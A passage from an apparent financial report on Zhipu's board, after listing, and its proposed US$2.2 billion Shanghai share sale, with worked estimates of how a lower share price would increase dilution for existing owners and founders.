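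The board has changed much less than the ownership. At the end of August, the executive and non-executive directors were the same as before the listing. The only change was among the three independent directors, where Xu Wenming had taken the seat intended for Tang Ying.

### A possible Shanghai listing

Zhipu may also sell shares in mainland China. On 1 June, its board proposed a listing on Shanghai's technology market, and Caproasia put the planned sale at US$2.2 billion. There is no sign that the sale had gone ahead by early December.

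Because the share price has fallen, that plan would now dilute existing owners more. In early June, when Zhipu was worth about US$88 billion, selling US$2.2 billion of new shares would have given buyers about 2.4% of the company. At the late-November value, raising the same sum would give buyers about 10% and reduce the founders' stake to less than 25%.
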